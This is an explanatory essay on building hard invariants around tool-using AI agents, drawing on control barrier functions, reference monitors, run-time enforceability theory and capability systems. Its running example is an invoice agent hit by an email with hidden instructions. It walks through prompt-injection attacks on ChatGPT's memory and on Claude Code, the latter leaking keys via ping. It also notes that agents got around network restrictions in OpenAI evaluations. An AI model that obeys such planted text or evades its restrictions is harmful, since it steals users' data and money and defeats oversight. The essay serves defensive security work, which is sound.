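# Where hard invariants for software agents could come from

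## What a hard invariant is and why software does not supply one by nature

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. A person gives it a goal in plain language. The model responds with a tool call, which asks the surrounding software to take a specific action, such as opening an email, saving a file or sending money to an account. The software acts on the request and returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next call based on everything it has read so far. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is done or something outside stops it. The model's text changes the world only through tool calls, so the Amazon engineer Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, focuses the problem of control on what an agent can do with its tools.

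A hard invariant is a statement about a system's state or history that stays true whatever the model outputs, provided stated assumptions hold. For example, "no single payment exceeds $500" can be a hard invariant, but "the agent pays only genuine invoices" almost certainly cannot, because a program would have to recognise a genuine invoice every time. Engineers can build invariants into the environment around an agent using methods such as narrow permissions, spending limits, type systems, data labels, guaranteed undo and formal rule languages.

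An example is a small company that runs an agent to read emails from suppliers, file the invoices in a shared folder and pay them. The company wants to limit the agent to $500 per payment and $5,000 per month. Someone then sends an email with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, telling the agent to pay an overdue balance of $4,800 to a new bank account and then delete last year's invoices.

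This is prompt injection, in which text in material the agent reads gets it to follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model takes in its owner's instructions and the supplier's email as one stream of tokens. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, but persistent attackers have kept getting past such markers, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and other groups. The paper describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which instructions planted in a document or web page got the app to store them in its long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation text.

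### How control engineering gets an invariant

Roboticists have faced a version of this problem for decades. A robot's planner may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse, yet engineers still want a guarantee that the robot will not hit anything. They get one by combining three things. The first is a model of the dynamics, a function f that gives the next state from the present state x and the command u. The second is a safe set, the states where some function h(x) is zero or more. The third is a safety filter, which checks each command from the planner and corrects any that would take the system out of the safe set.

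Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a system can satisfy a limit now and already have no way to avoid violating it a moment later. So h has to be chosen to make the safe set control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some available command keeps the system there.

Take a car driving towards a wall, with brakes that can slow it by at most 10 m/s², the figure in the emergency-braking example of *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The obvious choice, h = d, fails. At 15 metres and 20 m/s the gap is positive, but the car needs 20 metres to stop, and under full braking it still hits the wall at 10 m/s. (*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes the same trap in adaptive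 cruise control.) The repair is to subtract the stopping distance:

h(d, v) = d − v²/20

The filter then enforces a condition on every step, which Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, state in this form:

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

If h starts at zero or above and every command meets the condition, then after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so it never goes negative. The number γ sets how fast the system may use up its margin.

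Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and the filter acts once a second. The stopping distance is 20 metres, so h = 40. If the planner proposes holding speed, a second later the car would be 40 metres away, still at 20 m/s, with h = 20. With γ = 0.5, the threshold is 20 and the command just passes. With γ = 0.25, the threshold is 30, so the filter substitutes the gentlest braking that meets it, about 4.4 m/s². Full braking would leave the car 45 metres away at 10 m/s, where h is again 40. Full braking never reduces h, so a permitted command always exists, as control invariance requires.

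This argument makes no assumptions about how the planner works. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as a monitor, a fallback and a rule for intervening, wrapped around any task controller. The planner can even be a language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which the model adjusts goals every few seconds or minutes while a fast inner loop maintains the guarantee.

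Even in a physical system, such guarantees depend on someone measuring the brakes, and a wet road makes f wrong. Engineers handle modest errors by assuming a bound on them and widening the margin. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of ways to authorise robots' actions, objects that many of these methods require known dynamics and a verified safe set, which a robot assembled from learned models and several vendors' controllers may not have. Still, the brakes have physical properties that engineers can measure and the planner cannot change.

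### What is missing in software

Applying the same construction to the invoice agent raises problems with each of the three ingredients. The agent's state includes the folder, the mailbox, the bank balance and whatever the suppliers' systems hold.

The dynamics depend on other people's code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a second case, involving Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Text hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys from a local file and put them into the hostname it gave to `ping`, a utility that checks whether another computer responds. `ping` looks up the hostname before it contacts the machine, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had let `ping` run without approval. An engineer who modelled `ping` as a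 harmless connectivity test would have had the wrong f. Even a correct model can go out of date when a vendor ships an update.

A single call can also change the state completely. The car's margin shrinks over seconds, so the filter can begin to brake while there is still room. A deletion empties the folder in one step, with no intermediate state in which a filter could start correcting. Any check therefore has to decide whether to allow the call before it runs.

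Software also has no natural measure of distance to harm. Distance to a wall can be measured in metres, but no such unit shows how close a company is to leaking its invoices, and two email addresses that differ by one letter can belong to a supplier and a thief. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies safety filters to language-model agents and leaves the engineer to design the measure. For a shopping assistant, it might be the user's bank balance minus a month's living costs, which works because money is already a number. Since the agent does not in general know the true dynamics, the filter learns by trial and error to estimate which situations lead to failure. In simulated driving and shopping, it caught danger more reliably than guardrails that classify text. But a learned estimate can be wrong, so the filter makes failures less frequent without ruling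 them out. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) reaches a similar point from theory. It defines admissible actions as those that keep the system in a safe set under every possible disturbance, but acknowledges that in practice neither the dynamics nor the set is fully known.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, try to rebuild the missing model. They replace the agent's transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "is in the protected directory" and "has confirmation". From logs of past runs, they estimate how each type of call changes those facts. They use these estimates to compute an upper bound on the probability that any agent behind the filter, even an adversarial one, causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. The bound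 holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent, over the sample of logs.

In a file-system sandbox, they built the filter from 4,000 logged runs of a well-behaved scripted agent and then tested it on live language models. In some runs, the first file the model read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, one version of the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, carried out the attack in 31 of 39 attempts. With the filter, none of 1,050 runs across seven controllers ended in harm. These are small models, so the 31 out of 39 does not show how a current frontier model would behave. But the filter's guarantee has the desired property of not depending on the model.

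The guarantee depends on the engineer listing every outcome that each type of call could have, and leaving one out breaks it. Logs alone are not enough to complete the list. One of the comparison filters treated the frequencies in the logs as the true probabilities. Because the logged agent had never done anything dangerous, this filter gave the dangerous outcomes a probability of zero, certified zero risk, and let an adversarial controller do harm on every trial. Mechanics rules out most outcomes for the car, but a person has to rule them out for the file system, and do so correctly.

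Software can usually stop safely, which is an advantage over the car. Pandya and colleagues note that an agent that refuses to steer at high speed can cause a crash. If the invoice agent halts and hands over to a person, the likely result is a late payment.

### The reference monitor

For the monthly limit, we can define a distance to the boundary. Let S be the total the company has paid this month, and let h = 5,000 − S be the number of dollars left before the limit. A payment of *a* dollars lowers h by exactly *a*. A filter that refuses any payment larger than h enforces the condition from the braking example with γ = 1. The invariant holds because someone has built the system so that every payment goes through one component that keeps the total.

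Computer security calls that component a reference monitor. It sits outside the model and permits or refuses every security-relevant action. In the example it is a small payment service between the agent and the bank. When the agent requests a payment of a dollars, the monitor permits it only if a is above zero and at most 500, and S + a is at most 5,000. It then adds a to S. The injected request for $4,800 fails on the first limit. The proof that the monthly total stays within bounds is an induction over payments, and it goes through for any model. (Which properties a monitor of this kind can enforce at all has a theory of its own.)

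The proof does assume that the monitor meets three conditions.

- It is always invoked. This is complete mediation: no action reaches its effect without passing the monitor. If the agent also has a browser logged in to the bank's website, the limits bind only the payments that happen to take the other route.
- It is tamper-proof. If the monitor keeps S in a file in the shared folder, the agent can set it back to zero. The ChatGPT memory attack was a failure of this sort, since outside text altered a store that the app treated as trustworthy.
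- It is small enough to verify. Three comparisons and an addition are within reach of careful inspection or formal proof. A general-purpose service with many features is much harder to check, and agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their network restrictions through just such a shared service.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the invoice agent, it includes the monitor and its rule, the operating system they run on, the isolation that keeps the agent away from the bank password, and the clock that determines when a new month starts. It does not include the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a second language model should not do the monitor's job either, because nobody can state exactly which actions it will allow, and an attacker can try to fool it too.

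### Whether to rely on the model

That paper's central claim is that designers must treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce security across the whole system. This applies whatever the cause of a failure, since an outsider's text, an ordinary mistake and a misaligned goal can all produce the same forbidden tool call. The paper cites a long record of attackers defeating defences built into models, first in computer vision and then in language models, without needing much more effort as the defences improved. It also analyses eleven attacks on real products and identifies the security principles each one broke. This analysis is good evidence that better-built systems would have stopped those attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop attacks nobody has tried yet.

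Work in the field more often emphasises training models to resist manipulation, which has real advantages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls around the model take engineering effort and make the agent slower and less useful. A rule that the agent may pay only suppliers on a fixed list also stops it from paying a legitimate new one. More important, many things people care about do not fit into a formal rule. "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what is sensitive in the circumstances, and a well-trained model can at least attempt that judgement. A payment service that only compares amounts cannot detect that a supplier's new bank account is unusual.

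Training cannot bound the worst case. Ramnauth and colleagues describe its guarantees as statistical rather than formal, and the difference matters most when an adversary picks the inputs. If training reduces the success rate of an injected instruction to one in a thousand, an attacker who sends a thousand emails still has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. That risk may be tolerable when the result is a wrongly worded reply, but probably not when it is a payment that the company cannot recall.

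The two approaches serve different purposes, and the position paper itself asks for both. By definition, only enforcement outside the model can yield a hard invariant. Within the limits that enforcement sets, the model's judgement still determines how much goes wrong, and better training may well save the company more money there than a tighter rule. Even a monitor that works perfectly can't close the specification gap, which is the difference between the rule a system enforces and the outcome people wanted.

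Each mechanism in the following sections is judged on what it keeps true, who checks it, what it assumes, and what harm it leaves possible. The payment limits, for example, keep each payment at or below $500 and each month's total at or below $5,000. The payment service checks them. This assumes that no other route to the bank exists, that the agent cannot alter the count, and that the service's code is correct. An attacker who knows the limits can still ask for ten payments of $500 instead of one of $4,800, and the agent can still delete last year's invoices.

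## What checking at run time can and cannot enforce

Refusing a forbidden action, as the payment service does, can enforce some rules but not others. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out a boundary between the two by considering every mechanism that observes a running program's steps and stops it when the next step would break a rule. These mechanisms include firewalls, reference monitors and most operating system protection.

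### Safety and liveness

A run of the agent can be treated as a sequence of actions, such as opening an email, filing an invoice or making a payment. The sequence is infinite if the agent never shuts down. Schneider argues that a stopping monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions.

- The rule must judge each run on its own, because the monitor has only the present run to go on.
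- Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair it. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation stand in the hope that a later action will put it right.
- Every violation must show after finitely many steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have grounds to act.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which say that nothing bad ever happens. Write P(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule". Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the definition in this form, for every run σ:

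not P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite prefix σ′ of σ such that not P(τ) for every run τ that begins with σ′

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite run σ has some continuation τ for which P(τ) holds, so it is never too late to comply. Five rules for the invoice agent differ in which of these definitions they meet.

| Rule | First sign of a violation | Kind | Can a stopping monitor enforce it? |
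|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays more than $5,000 in a month | The payment that passes the limit | Safety | Yes |
| After opening the invoice folder, the agent sends no email | The first email after that | Safety | Yes |
| The agent eventually pays every invoice | None at any finite point | Liveness | No |
| The agent pays every invoice within 30 days | The end of day 30 | Safety | No |
| Last year's invoices have no influence on emails to suppliers | None in any single run | Not a property of single runs | No |

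A monitor cannot enforce the third rule because an agent that has left an invoice unpaid for a year could still pay it tomorrow. The monitor therefore never has grounds to stop the agent, and stopping it would only make payment impossible. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken money for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

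Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the agent. If the deadline were instead 30 of the agent's own actions, the monitor could keep the rule from being broken by halting the agent before the thirtieth, but the invoice would still be unpaid.

Most monitors for agents refuse a call and let the agent continue, which doesn't expand the set of rules they can enforce. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate on travel bookings and similar tasks that can block wrong actions but can't make the agent take the right ones, so the failures that remain are omissions.

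*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reworks the theory for gates that decide before an irreversible tool call. It requires a gate to be sound, meaning it never lets a violation take effect, and transparent, meaning it never alters a run that obeys the rule. A gate can be both for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable prefixes it can recognise.

A run-time check can guarantee a rule only if it can reliably recognise violations. "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" is formally a safety property, but no program recognises personal information without error, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge such as a language model. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them malicious, from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. When the target was to miss at most 10 percent of the malicious instructions, Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B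 missed 1 percent and blocked 78 percent of the harmless ones. This over-blocking is partly due to the small sample. Only about seventeen malicious examples were available for setting the threshold, so the method had to use a threshold that caught them all. A larger sample would probably reduce the false alarms, but it would not make the judge's verdict a hard invariant.

A monitor also enforces a rule only over the events it receives. Schneider's version of the second rule in the table covers only the ways of sending a message that an engineer has listed, and the `ping` leak from Claude Code used one that nobody had listed. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured a related gap, in which someone revokes a permission after the check but before the action. In simulations of such changes, a check made only at approval let through all 4,403 invalid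 actions. A second check at the moment of execution blocked all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid actions. But on a separate suite of 2,560 attacks, the same mechanism allowed an invalid effect in 25 percent, because the suite included conditions that the mechanism did not track.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues study a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton. It can suppress an action while letting the agent continue as if the action had happened, and it can insert actions of its own.

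Suppose the company wants every payment to have an entry in its ledger, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A stopping monitor can't enforce this, because the payment breaks the rule until the agent writes the entry in its next action. An edit automaton holds the payment until the agent writes the entry, then releases both. If the agent never writes the entry, the automaton never releases the payment. Databases handle transactions similarly.

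This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so a run that satisfies it keeps reaching points where the monitor can release what it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "an agent that does anything eventually writes an audit record".

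A monitor still cannot enforce "the agent eventually pays every invoice" once invoices overlap. Suppose the second invoice arrives before the agent pays the first, the third before it pays the second, and so on forever. The agent pays each one, so the run obeys the rule, but some invoice is always outstanding. A monitor that waits until no invoice is outstanding would hold the payments forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument for resources that a program opens and closes. The monitor could insert the payments itself, but it would then alter runs in which the agent was about to pay anyway, and it would pay forged invoices as well as real ones.

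A monitor also can't hold back an action unless the action can wait. It can't pretend to send an email if the agent needs the recipient's reply to continue. Ray proves a similar limit for the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation comes, but a gate in front of an irreversible transfer must allow or refuse it immediately. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it refuses, it blocks runs that would have complied. Engineers can recover some of the lost ability to enforce rules by changing the tool. If the payment service accepts drafts and sends them to the bank each evening, the monitor can withdraw a draft until then.

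### Rules that compare runs

The fifth rule in the table concerns secrecy. Suppose a supplier asks when to expect payment and the agent answers "Friday". Whether that answer leaks the company's bank balance depends on what the agent would have answered with a different balance. If it would have said "Friday" either way, the supplier learns nothing. The rule therefore compares runs that differ only in the secret, and a monitor has only one of them. (The formal name for such a rule is noninterference.)

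Refusing more actions can even leak information. Suppose the balance may be high or low and the agent may answer "Thursday" or "Friday", with all four combinations equally likely. The answer then reveals nothing about the balance. But if a monitor forbids "Thursday" when the balance is low and "Friday" when it is high, each answer reveals the balance, even though the monitor has only removed runs. Removing runs can't violate a safety property, because any subset of good runs contains only good runs.

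A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. If email were the only way for the information to get out, the rule could be "After opening the invoice folder, the agent sends no email." But this would also stop the agent from sending a supplier a harmless receipt, because it approximates a rule about many runs with one that can be checked on a single run.

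### Checking code before it runs

Compilers and program analysers can analyse all possible runs of a program at once, but they also have a limit. Suppose the invoice agent writes a script to pay forty invoices, and the company wants a checker to determine from the script whether it could ever make a payment over $500.

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program in a general-purpose language. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property.

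The reason is the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. If M makes no payments, a script that runs M on w and then pays $501 breaks the limit exactly when M stops. A checker that was right about every payment script would therefore solve the halting problem. *SoK* (2025) uses a similar construction to show that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions.

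A checker that always gives an answer and never passes a dangerous script must therefore reject some harmless ones. For example, a checker that accepts only scripts in which every payment is a fixed number no greater than 500 would reject a safe script that reads amounts from a file and skips any above 500. One way to accept more safe scripts is to require the script's author to supply a proof that the script is safe. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes, as *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, which applies this idea to programs.

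The payment service can still enforce the limit. It doesn't have to predict whether the script will ever request $501, because it can wait for the request and refuse it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) concludes from similar theorems that the safety of agents with tools can't be decided, certified or enforced after the fact. That is plausible as a claim about whether an arbitrary agent could ever run some dangerous program, but it doesn't apply to every rule. A payment cap, for example, is easy to enforce at run time even though whether a script will exceed it is undecidable in advance.

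### Whether a permission can spread

So far the rules have been fixed, but permissions change as people and agents share files and create accounts. The company may want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give its agent the right to read the payroll.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models the question with an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or process, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A command changes the matrix if certain rights are present. It can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not hold it before.

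They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells. Each subject stands for a cell, and its rights over itself record the symbol written there. Another right marks the cell the machine is reading and the state it is in, and an "own" right links each subject to the next. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and running off the end of the tape creates a new subject. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen.

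Some restrictions on commands make the question decidable. If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm exists, but no command can both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. If commands can't create anything, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody has an efficient general method for problems in that class. Harrison and colleagues did not think the general undecidability result should discourage people who verify operating systems, but it meant those people had to work on restricted or individual cases.

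One such case is the take-grant model, which Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980) presents as a response to the 1976 result. The model represents permissions as arrows in a graph and has four fixed rules for changing them.

- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
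- Create: x can make a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up its own rights.

When every node is a subject, p can acquire a right over q exactly when some s already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects p to s. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph. The condition that covers passive objects is longer but just as fast to check.

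The direction of a take or grant right doesn't matter because subjects can cooperate. Suppose the invoice agent can grant rights to a filing assistant, and the assistant can read the payroll. The agent creates a new object over which it holds both take and grant, and gives the assistant the grant right over it. The assistant grants the object its right to read the payroll, and the agent takes that right from the object. The test assumes that every subject will help in this way. This assumption suits agents that an outsider's text can induce to help, though it may seem pessimistic for human users.

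What anyone can prove about a permission system depends on the form of its rules. The take-grant model has a fast test because its rules are fixed, so a company can't add one such as "transfer this right only if two managers hold approval rights". Ray finds a similar boundary in rules for agents. If a rule set uses suitably restricted counters that only go up, such as a total paid to each supplier, an algorithm can determine whether the rules ever forbid anything. If it uses two counters that can also go down and that the rules can test for zero, the question is undecidable. A gate can still enforce such rules, but no general tool can find every rule set of this kind that never forbids anything.

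### Bounds estimated from logs

The filter that Baheri and Wei built from logs makes a different kind of promise. They choose a risk budget ε and a failure rate δ for the certificate, and prove a statement of this form:

P_logs [ for every agent behind the filter, P(irreversible harm within T calls) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns a single task, and the outer one concerns the draw of the logs. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of the sets of logs that the company might have collected would lead to a filter that meets the budget. This 95 percent is not the share of tasks that end safely, and the company can't tell whether its own set of logs is among those that lead to a filter that exceeds the budget.

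The calculation works by assuming that the logs are somewhat misleading. For each combination of situation and call, it considers every set of outcome probabilities within a distance β of the observed frequencies, and takes the most dangerous:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) R / δ ) )

n is the number of observations used, k the number of possible outcomes and R the number of combinations with more than one possible outcome. With 4,000 observations, two outcomes, 50 combinations and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.06, and half of that probability can move from one outcome to the other. If a call misfired in 12 percent of the logs, the calculation allows for a misfire rate of about 15 percent.

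Baheri and Wei checked the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They set a risk budget of 10 percent over 16 steps and drew 100 sets of logs at each of two sample sizes. The true worst-case risk stayed within the budget every time. With the larger sample, it averaged 0.8 percent, against a certified 7.4 percent, so the bound was conservative.

This guarantee permits some harm even when every assumption holds. A risk budget of 5 percent per task would allow a 99 percent chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent tasks. The $5,000 limit has no such allowance, so its protection doesn't weaken as payments accumulate. The certificate also assumes that the chosen yes-or-no facts capture everything relevant about the past. Logs can expose a bad choice of facts, as they did when Baheri and Wei deleted "has confirmation", but they can't prove that the chosen facts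 are sufficient. A vendor's update can also make the old logs outdated.

In return, the method can handle risks that no exact rule captures, such as a tool that sometimes malfunctions. A company could use it to decide how much freedom to give an agent within limits that don't depend on probabilities.

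## Capabilities: permission carried by an unforgeable reference

The payment service in the running example limits what the agent can spend, but the agent can still delete last year's invoices because its account can change any file in the shared folder. A capability system would instead give the agent a reference that permits a specific action, such as adding a file to that folder, and the agent could not act on anything for which it had no reference. The idea dates from the 1960s, but its best-known justification is an accident from around 1977.

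### The confused deputy

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) that a customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

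The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, because it acts with permissions from two sources and cannot indicate which one a request relies on. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but someone would have had to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two sets of permissions, but soon found programs that needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

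A prompt-injected agent with a user's full credentials is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier can't move money out of the company's account, but the agent can. Hidden text in the supplier's email gives the agent an account number, just as the customer gave the compiler a file name. The bank checks the company's credentials and finds them valid. This kind of permission is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it.

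The agent is harder to fix than the compiler, whose two purposes Tymshare's programmers could have kept apart with the right tools. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but not remove it. Capabilities limit what a confused agent can affect, but they don't remove that risk either.

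### References in place of names

Dennis and Van Horn described the mechanism in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). Each computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read, write or execute it. The trusted core of the system keeps the list, and the program refers to an entry by its position number. A program can supply any number, but the number can only select an entry already on its list.

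The same arrangement works for a language model, which can output any text, including the path of the payroll file. If the software around the model opens whatever path it receives, the agent has ambient authority over the file system. If the software accepts only references to items on the agent's list, such as "item 3", outputting the payroll path has no effect.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes references to them to `cat`. `cat` could do its job with no other access, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all of the user's permissions.

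A payment tool that takes an account number and an amount works like `cp`. The company could instead give the agent a separate reference for each approved supplier, with the bank account already fixed inside it. The agent then couldn't use the account number in the injected email, because the tool would have no argument for it. The agent could still pay the wrong approved supplier. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that isn't confused, but doesn't guarantee it. They compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door.

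### What the agent can reach

Miller, in the thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), sets out the object-capability model, which treats a whole system as a graph. Its nodes are objects, each with some code and some references to other objects. An object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference, and messages can carry references. There are four ways for an object to come to hold a reference:

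- Initial conditions: it has the reference when the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: it creates the other object.
- Endowment: its creator already has the reference and passes it on at creation.
- Introduction: a third object has references to both and sends one of them the reference to the other.

None of these can connect two parts of the graph that aren't already connected, so the company can prove a limit on the invoice agent.

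Suppose the agent starts with references to three small programs. The mail reader has a reference to the mailbox and returns the text of messages. The filing program has a reference to the invoice folder. It accepts new files, rejects any file whose name is already in use, and has no delete operation. The payment program has references to the bank account and the monthly total. The launcher that started the agent has a reference to the agent. The payroll and the rest of the company's files are elsewhere in the graph, and the agent has no reference to any of them.

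Let A be the agent and everything it creates, and let G be the launcher and the three programs. The invariant is:

every reference that a member of A holds points to a member of A or G

The invariant holds at the start. When a member of A creates an object, the new object joins A and gets only references that its creator had. References that members of A pass to each other already satisfy the invariant. Only a reference passed in from outside A could break it, and this can't happen if, once the agent is running, the members of G send the agent only data and never give anyone else a reference to it. The invariant then holds after every step, whatever the model outputs. Because effects travel only along references, the agent can add invoices but can't delete them, and it can reach the bank account only through the payment program's checks.

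The proof relies on the code of the programs in G. An analysis of the arrows alone would have to assume that the payment program might hand over its reference to the bank, much as the take-grant test assumes that every subject will cooperate. Miller recommends using what is known about the code of trusted objects, because this gives a tighter limit that is still safe.

Miller also distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes effects that an object can cause through other objects. The agent has no permission to use the bank account, but it has authority to move $500 out of it. A security review that lists only direct access would miss that authority.

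### Narrowing, revoking and delegating

A plain reference gives full and permanent access to an object. The owner can limit that access by placing another object in between, as the company does with the filing program. This is called attenuation.

Revocation works in a similar way. Miller and Shapiro describe a pattern that Redell published in 1974, in which the owner creates a forwarder and a switch. The agent gets the forwarder, which passes its messages to the folder, and the owner keeps the switch. When the owner uses the switch, the forwarder loses its reference to the folder. The agent's reference to the forwarder then no longer reaches the folder, and neither does any copy the agent gave to others. A clock can operate the switch to make permission expire, but the clock then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

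Between separate computers, a signed token usually takes the place of a reference. One design, the macaroon, lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for groups of agents, uses macaroons so that each agent can narrow a token's permissions without contacting the issuer. But a token is a string of bits, so it can travel anywhere text can. If it appears in the model's input, an attacker can plant instructions in an email telling the agent to send it out. The software around the model should therefore hold the token and present it on the agent's behalf.

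Agents also pass work to other agents. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, let a sub-agent's grant only narrow its parent's:

- purpose(child) falls within purpose(parent)
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

Labels are the kinds of data the sub-agent may handle, and depth is the number of further delegations allowed. If the invoice agent uses a sub-agent to read scanned invoices, it could grant permission only to read the scans and return text, with a depth of zero. If hidden instructions in a scan led the sub-agent to request a payment or try to create a helper, the monitor would refuse either request. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so a paused worker can't resume after someone has cancelled the task.

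Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed tokens. That average is small mostly because each simulated task needed so little. It also doesn't grow as the company adds systems, which is the more useful result. The tokens were also tied to the identity of the program that held them, but a thief who could imitate that identity could still use a stolen token.

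### AgentCap, step by step

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities to agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

A developer first writes a policy. In the published banking example, the entry for sending money permits two purposes, paying a bill and sending a payment, and requires the agent to already hold permission to check the balance. Each permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The entry also marks the recipient as a protected argument. Other entries can forbid an agent from holding two dangerous permissions together, or specify which kinds of agent may delegate to which.

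When the agent proposes a payment, it also declares a purpose. A policy engine outside the model then checks seven conditions, including whether the policy permits that purpose and whether the recipient came from a trusted source. The declared purpose gives little protection, since the model supplies it and an attacker may be influencing the model. The recipient check gives more protection because the engine records where values first appeared and refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. This would stop the injected payment of $4,800, but it would also stop the first payment to a genuine new supplier whose bank details appear only in an email.

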